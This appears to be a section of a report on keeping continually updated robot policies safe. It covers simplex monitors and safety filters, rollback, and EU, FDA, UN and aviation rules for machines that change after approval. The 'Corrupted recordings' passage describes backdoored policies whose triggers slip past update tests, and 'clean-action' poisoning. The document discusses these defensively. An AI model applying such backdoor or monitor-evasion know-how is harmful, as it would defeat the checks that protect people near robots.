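A *simplex architecture* keeps a simple, verified controller as a backup. The learned policy normally controls the robot, while a monitor watches the robot's state and switches to the backup when danger approaches. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work on testing new controllers and updating control systems safely while they run.

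The monitor has to switch to the reserve controller while that controller can still prevent harm. Suppose the reserve controller brakes at 2 m/s² and takes 0.1 seconds to act. From 1 m/s, the gripper covers 0.1 m before braking starts and 0.25 m while it brakes. If it has to stay 0.3 m from a person, the monitor has to switch when the gripper is at least 0.65 m away. This distance depends on the speed, the brakes and the delay, but not on the policy.

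For more complex systems, engineers calculate a *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the reserve controller is sure to return the machine to a stable state. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, point out that a cautious estimate of this region restricts the learned controller more than necessary. Their system chooses among several reserve controllers as conditions change. It kept a mobile robot safe both when they deliberately introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving. They note that one drawback of filters is chattering, in which commands switch rapidly back and forth.

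Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated parts of the same computer, so a crash, delay or cyberattack in the neural network's part shouldn't disable the monitor. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and found that the fallback controller prevented faults caused by the learned one. They also warn that repeatedly switching between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable.

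A robot arm is harder to protect this way because stopping isn't always safe. An arm that freezes while its gripper is pinching a finger prolongs the injury, and one that freezes while pouring hot tea keeps pouring. The reserve controller would have to recognise these situations, which makes it more complex and harder to verify.

### What survives an update

Huang and colleagues found some direct evidence that a filter keeps working when the policy changes. They tested two VLAs, each trained on three different sets of demonstrations, and recorded no collisions in 240 filtered episodes with familiar types of obstacle. By the rule of three, that puts the collision rate in such conditions below about 1.3%. Without the filter, avoidance depended on the policy's weights. Two versions of π0.5 that had learned varied routes for the sponge task avoided collisions in only 80% and 65% of episodes with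 familiar obstacles, and in 50% and 35% with unfamiliar ones.

Updating a policy can still void a safety filter's guarantee if the policy and the filter share perception. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by the VLA's own attention, meaning the parts of the image the network relies on. This saves computation, but retraining the policy can shift its attention and make the filter locate obstacles less accurately, even though the filter's formula hasn't changed. A fleet that retrains a shared person detector on its own recordings runs the same risk.

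Some hazards are hard to express as distances. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) learns its barrier function h from a world model's internal descriptions of images. In one hardware test, the robot without the filter always lifted a bag and spilled its contents, which a rule about distances would not have prevented. But if engineers update the world model, the same internal description may no longer correspond to the same scene, so they would have to retrain and retest the barrier function too.

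A simplex monitor that measures only distance and speed also still works after a policy update, but monitors that track the policy itself may not. Agia's monitor detects erratic behaviour by comparing a policy's successive plans where they overlap in time, and raises an alarm when they differ too much. A new checkpoint's plans may normally differ more or less than the old one's did, so the alarm threshold would need checking after each update.

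For these reasons, engineers should keep the filter, its sensors and its perception software out of the learning loop, and update them separately from the policy. Even then, a filter protects only against the harms its formula covers. For example, a robot has to touch a shoe to pack it, so protecting the toe requires a limit on force rather than a rule that keeps the gripper away from obstacles.

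### The same fault in every robot

The AgiBot fleet's 16 robots share one policy, so a bad update reaches all of them. Suppose 1% of updates introduce a dangerous fault. If the robots learned separately, there would be a 15% chance that at least one had a fault after each received an update, but almost no chance that all did. With a shared policy, there is a 1% chance that all 16 have the fault, and otherwise none do. The average number of faulty robots is 0.16 either way. Sharing a policy makes dangerous faults less frequent but worse when they happen, because no unaffected robot is left to take over the work.

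A rare fault can also cause frequent injuries across a large fleet. If a fault injures someone once in 10,000 boxes, a robot that packs 120 boxes a day causes an injury about every 83 days, and a fleet of 1,000 causes 12 a day. Staged release reduces the number of robots exposed to the fault at first. A filter that doesn't share software or training data with the policy also helps, because the same mistake is then less likely to disable both.

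### Corrupted recordings

A fleet that learns from its surroundings can also learn from people who want it to misbehave. They can influence the next policy at every site by controlling what the robots see, how supervisors correct them or which attempts count as successes.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of threats to VLAs, cites work on *backdoors*, which make a policy behave normally until a particular trigger appears. An ordinary update gate would probably miss a backdoor, because its test episodes are unlikely to include the trigger. The survey also cites an attack labelled "clean-action", which suggests that the recorded actions look normal. If so, reviewing the recordings for bad movements would not be enough.

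It is unclear how easily such an attack would work through deployment learning. The evaluations of RECAP, the AgiBot fleet and Robo-COP used data from the researchers' own robots, so the results reveal little about how well these systems resist deliberate corruption.

Provenance checks are a sensible defence against tampering. Engineers can use RoboLineage's records to detect tampering with a stored episode, but not to detect a misleading scene that the robot recorded accurately. To catch a misleading scene, they need evidence from another source, such as a force sensor or a person inspecting the finished box.

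Limiting how much data any one site contributes also helps, but the limit should apply separately to each kind of situation. Suppose a site supplies 100 of 10,000 episodes, or 1%, but all 100 show soft slippers. If slippers make up 1% of the work elsewhere, the other sites supply about 99 slipper episodes, so this one site provides about half of the slipper data. Engineers could train one policy with a site's data and one without it, then investigate any difference in how the two handle such items.

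Filters limit the damage if these defences fail. A corrupted policy can output a dangerous speed command, but it can't change the filter's limit unless the attacker can also corrupt the filter's sensors or software. In Nesti and colleagues' design, a layer of software beneath both parts of the computer can shut down the learned part if it behaves abnormally and restore a trusted backup.

### What rollback can undo

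*Rollback* means reloading an earlier checkpoint, which restores the policy's weights exactly. TT-VLA in effect rolls back before every episode. For a policy that learns for months, rollback requires saved versions of everything that affects its behaviour, not only its weights.

Old weights work properly only with the old range that software used to turn the policy's outputs into movements, and this range is easy to overlook. Robo-COP's written memory may contain advice that suits only the rejected policy, and a critic that learned from mislabelled episodes can push the next policy towards the same fault. Rollback doesn't change the robot's tools or sensors, so a filter adjusted for one version of them has to match the version in use.

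Rollback is also too slow to serve as an emergency stop. In Pan and colleagues' fleet, robots load new weights only between episodes. Under that rule, a robot that has just begun a five-minute job would keep using the bad policy for nearly five minutes after engineers ordered the rollback. Engineers therefore need to stop the robots before restoring the old policy.

Engineers also have to choose carefully which version to restore. If corrupted recordings entered the training data three months ago, last week's checkpoint may contain the same backdoor. Engineers then have to find the last version that predates those recordings, remove them from storage and retrain. Restoring an older policy also brings back its faults, and the policy may work poorly if the warehouse has since changed its boxes or grippers.

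Because rollback can't undo physical harm, a robot that could injure someone depends on protections that act before contact.

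## What do safety rules say about machines that change after approval?

Safety laws generally require a manufacturer to show that a machine is safe before selling it. The manufacturer or an independent body checks one design, and the approval then covers every machine built to it. This works for a saw, which does the same thing in its tenth year as in its first. A robot that gets a new policy every week will run about 52 new policies in its first year, none of which were part of the approval tests.

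Suppose a hospital delivery robot carries linen and medicines between wards and has an arm for opening doors and pressing lift buttons. Every weekend its maker retrains the policy on that week's episodes and installs the result. In the *scanner design*, a laser scanner with fixed software stops the robot when someone gets too close. In the *camera design*, a neural network that recognises people stops the robot instead, and the maker retrains that network every week too.

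### The EU Machinery Regulation

Machinery sold in Europe still falls under a 2006 directive. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will replace it on 20 January 2027.

Most manufacturers will be able to do their own *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the safety requirements. For six categories, they will need a *notified body*, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. Two of the six concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that rely on machine learning for a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the stricter procedure applies only to the built-in systems.

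A *safety function* is one meant to eliminate or reduce a risk. Driving to a ward isn't a safety function, even though bad driving could hurt someone, so the weekly policy in the scanner design doesn't fall under the machine-learning categories. The person detector in the camera design does, so the maker needs a notified body for the detector but not for the rest of the robot.

The maker can choose among three procedures:

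- *Type-examination*: the notified body examines a design, and the manufacturer makes sure that each machine matches it.
- *Full quality assurance*: the notified body assesses the manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing its machines.
- *Unit verification*: the notified body examines each machine individually.

Full quality assurance probably suits weekly retraining best, because it focuses on how the manufacturer works. Type-examination and unit verification both assess a machine that will have changed within a week.

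The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase seems to describe a system that keeps changing after sale, but Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads it as also covering models that stay frozen after training. It argues that such models are unpredictable in the ways that worry regulators, whether or not they continue to learn. On this reading, the maker of the person detector would still need a notified body to assess it even if the detector were frozen. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the wider reading. But the narrower reading is hard to apply to the detector in the camera design, which doesn't exactly evolve by itself. Its maker retrains it on a computer elsewhere and then installs the new version.

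The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation could settle the matter, but it isn't ready and won't be legally binding. Experts endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on protecting control software from tampering. The editors had still not agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by the consultancy IBF Solutions last updated on 11 November.

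### When an update counts as a new machine

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including a new conformity assessment. (Private users who modify their own machines are exempt.) A change is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
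- It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The weekly retraining doesn't meet the first condition, because the maker planned it. So the robot doesn't legally become a new machine, however many updates it receives, even if the fiftieth policy behaves quite differently from the first.

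Suppose the hospital's own engineers fine-tune the policy in a way the maker never planned, and the robot starts passing patients more closely. This change meets the first two conditions but may not meet the third, because the obvious remedy is to retrain the policy or restore the old one, which requires no new guard. The hospital would then not become the robot's manufacturer, even though it had made the robot more dangerous. The example is plausible because Physical Intelligence has trialled customer fine-tuning.

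The Commission's original proposal was broader. Its preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)202* (2023), would count an unforeseen change as substantial if the machine might no longer meet the safety requirements. It gives the example of users uploading software that the manufacturer did not foresee. The hospital's fine-tuning fits that description well.

A manufacturer that plans for its machine to change must meet other requirements in return. In its initial risk assessment, the manufacturer must include the hazards it can foresee from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times.

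The strictest requirement is that neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this explicitly includes the learning phase. This is a serious obstacle for the camera design, because any weekly update might make the detector worse at recognising, say, a patient in a wheelchair. The maker would need a convincing way to catch the loss before installing the update. The scanner design avoids much of this problem by keeping the safety function separate from the parts that learn, for the same reason that engineers should keep a safety filter separate from the policy.

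The Machinery Regulation also requires the control system to keep a record of each version of the safety software for five years after its upload, and software-based safety systems to keep data on their safety decisions for one year. After five years of weekly updates, the log for the camera design would list about 260 versions of the detector.

For the scanner design, the log might list only one version, although 260 different policies had driven the robot. The log must also cover "interventions", which might include installing a new policy, and the machine has to collect evidence of changes to its software. That evidence might not include a copy of the old weights, though. An investigator who wants to know why the robot hit someone in March would need the policy running at the time, and the Regulation doesn't clearly require anyone to keep it.

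### ISO 10218 and robots outside factories

Manufacturers usually meet general legal requirements by following detailed technical standards. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218. In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of Part 1, which covers the robot itself (ISO, 2025). The main changes cover functional safety, cybersecurity and robots that share a workspace with people. They don't include machine learning, and no heading in the table of contents refers to learned or changing behaviour. The changes that ISO (2025) lists for Part 2, which covers finished installations, don't include machine learning either.

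Much of the standard still applies to a learning robot. Part 1 has sections on monitoring speed, limiting movement, stopping, and keeping a distance from people. A manufacturer that keeps these functions independent of the policy can retrain the policy without altering them, as with a safety filter.

However, the hospital robot falls outside the standard. ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and that allow only working adults near the robot. It excludes service robots that the public can approach, and Part 2 doesn't cover the hazards of mounting a robot on a mobile platform.

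The standard's legal position is about to change, even for factory robots. The Commission listed both parts as harmonised standards under the 2006 directive on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive less than five months after that listing, so manufacturers may need a new listing to get the same benefit.

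### The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendments

The AI Act of 2024 deals with continued learning more directly. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some safety components of products. Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain. If the hospital robot learned to avoid a crowded corridor, for example, it would record few episodes there and might never learn to handle it.

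Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the developer settled it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This exemption is narrower than the one in the Machinery Regulation, which covers any change the manufacturer foresaw or planned. A manufacturer that plans to "improve the policy every week" might satisfy the Machinery Regulation, but the AI Act requires the change itself to be settled and documented.

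The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how these articles affect robots. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so most of the Act, including Articles 15(4) and 43(4), no longer applies to machinery directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, describes this as a late amendment that was long contentious.

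The Commission's new machinery requirements will have to reflect the AI Act's rules on feedback loops, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They won't have to include Article 43's condition that developers settle changes in advance. Unless the Commission adds a similar condition, whether a retrained robot needs a new assessment will still depend on the looser test in the Machinery Regulation.

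The requirements may not cover the weekly policy in the scanner design. They will apply to high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus changed the definition of the safety components that can count as high-risk. Under its preamble, systems that serve only purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance do not have a safety function. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people's health or safety, and a policy that can drive a heavy robot into a patient arguably qualifies.

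The Machinery Regulation will apply to the hospital robot from January 2027, but the AI requirements may not apply for another 18 months. In a note, Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) also concludes that the amendment doesn't immediately create new duties for all machinery. In the meantime, EU countries may allow makers of AI-enabled machinery to test high-risk systems in real conditions, under a plan agreed with the authorities. A hospital could use such a trial to find out what weekly updates do before anyone relies on them.

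### Medical devices

Medical devices stay under the AI Act's direct rules. A type of device on the market before August 2028 is exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to avoid large improvements, including some that would make the device safer. The amended article sets no threshold for how much retraining counts as a significant change.

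The United States has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. A delivery robot wouldn't normally count as a medical device there, but a robot that operates on patients would. Since a change in the law in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan has three parts:

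- a description of the planned changes, including whether they happen automatically and whether they are the same on every device or differ from site to site;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

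The changes must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use. For a hospital robot, an acceptable change might be "retrain the door-opening skill on new door handles, with speed and force limits unchanged". "Learn whatever improves deliveries" would almost certainly be too vague. If an update fails a test in the protocol, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

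Under a plan, the manufacturer can collect data, retrain in its own laboratory, test the result and release a new fixed version, so the device need not learn while it treats patients. In 2019 the FDA described the AI devices it had authorised until then as typically "locked", meaning that the same input always gives the same output. By 2025 it had not announced that it had authorised any device that learns continuously in use. The guidance allows for automatic updates, but the manufacturer would have to specify in advance how the device tests them.

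### Road vehicles and aircraft

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, sets rules for the software updates that carmakers send to vehicles already on the road. A manufacturer must have a *software update management system*, which an approval authority audits. The manufacturer must check whether each update affects any part of the vehicle that needed approval and, if it does, go back to the authority before releasing it. An identification number links the software on a vehicle to its approval, so an inspector can check whether the two match. If an update fails to install, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

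Under rules like these, the maker of the hospital robot would have to compare each Monday's policy with the approved one. That is hard with a neural network. An engineer who changes one line of braking code can often tell which functions it affects, but retraining changes millions of weights and could affect any skill. The maker would have to rely on tests or ask the authority every week.

The UN forum for vehicle rules has also drafted a regulation on automated driving systems and scheduled a vote for June 2026. New UN regulations take about six months to enter into force after adoption, so on that timetable it can't bind anyone before early 2027. The draft relies on audits, tests, monitoring on the road and a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A safety case suits changing software better than a single pass mark because the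 manufacturer can revise the argument after an update, though it must produce new evidence for any part the update undermines.

Aviation regulators distinguish most sharply between AI that is fixed before it enters service and AI that continues to change in operation. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration calls these *learned* and *learning* AI, and plans to address learned AI first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance for machine learning covers systems that learn before they enter service and excludes learning in operation. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account in future aviation rules on AI safety components.

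By these definitions, a robot that changes its weights during a task, as with TT-VLA, is clearly a learning system. The hospital robot runs a fixed policy from Monday to Sunday, so it could count as a new learned system each week. An aviation regulator would then expect evidence for each one, which would probably rule out weekly updates.

### Fixed versions or continuing updates

The argument against fixed versions is that waiting for approval can delay a safety fix. Suppose 100 hospital robots each make 50 deliveries a day, and a fault in their policy injures someone once in every 50,000 deliveries. Together they make 5,000 deliveries a day, so the fault injures one person every ten days on average. If a corrected policy has to wait 90 days for approval, about nine people will be injured in the meantime. If it goes out within a week, the expected number is below one.

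This overstates the harm of waiting if the maker already knows about the fault, because the maker can stop the robots or slow them down. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to immediately correct, withdraw or recall a machine when they have reason to believe it doesn't comply. But hospitals need the robots' deliveries, and a maker that can fix a fault quickly has less reason to play it down.

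If 1% of updates introduce a dangerous fault that testing misses, a robot updated 52 times a year has a 41% chance of receiving at least one such fault in that year. Frequent updates also make it harder to say who is responsible for the version in use. Formally, the manufacturer takes responsibility for a machine's compliance by signing a declaration of conformity, which it must keep up to date. But a fault could come from another company's base model, from recordings made in a different hospital, or from local fine-tuning that the manufacturer never planned. If the fine-tuning doesn't count as a substantial modification, the manufacturer remains formally responsible for a robot whose behaviour someone else has changed.

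A change plan like the FDA's is a compromise in which the regulator approves a range of changes and a way of testing them, and the manufacturer remains responsible for every version within that range. This works best when the plan doesn't allow changes to whatever could cause the worst injuries, such as the robot's top speed and the scanner, because no weekly test could rule out rare harms.

Experience in use can't fill that gap either if versions change too fast. By the rule of three, the 100 robots would need 30 days without an injury to show that a policy injures people less than once in 50,000 deliveries. With weekly updates, no version runs for more than seven days. Monthly updates would give each version just enough time, but a known fault could stay in use for up to three weeks longer unless the plan also allowed urgent fixes.
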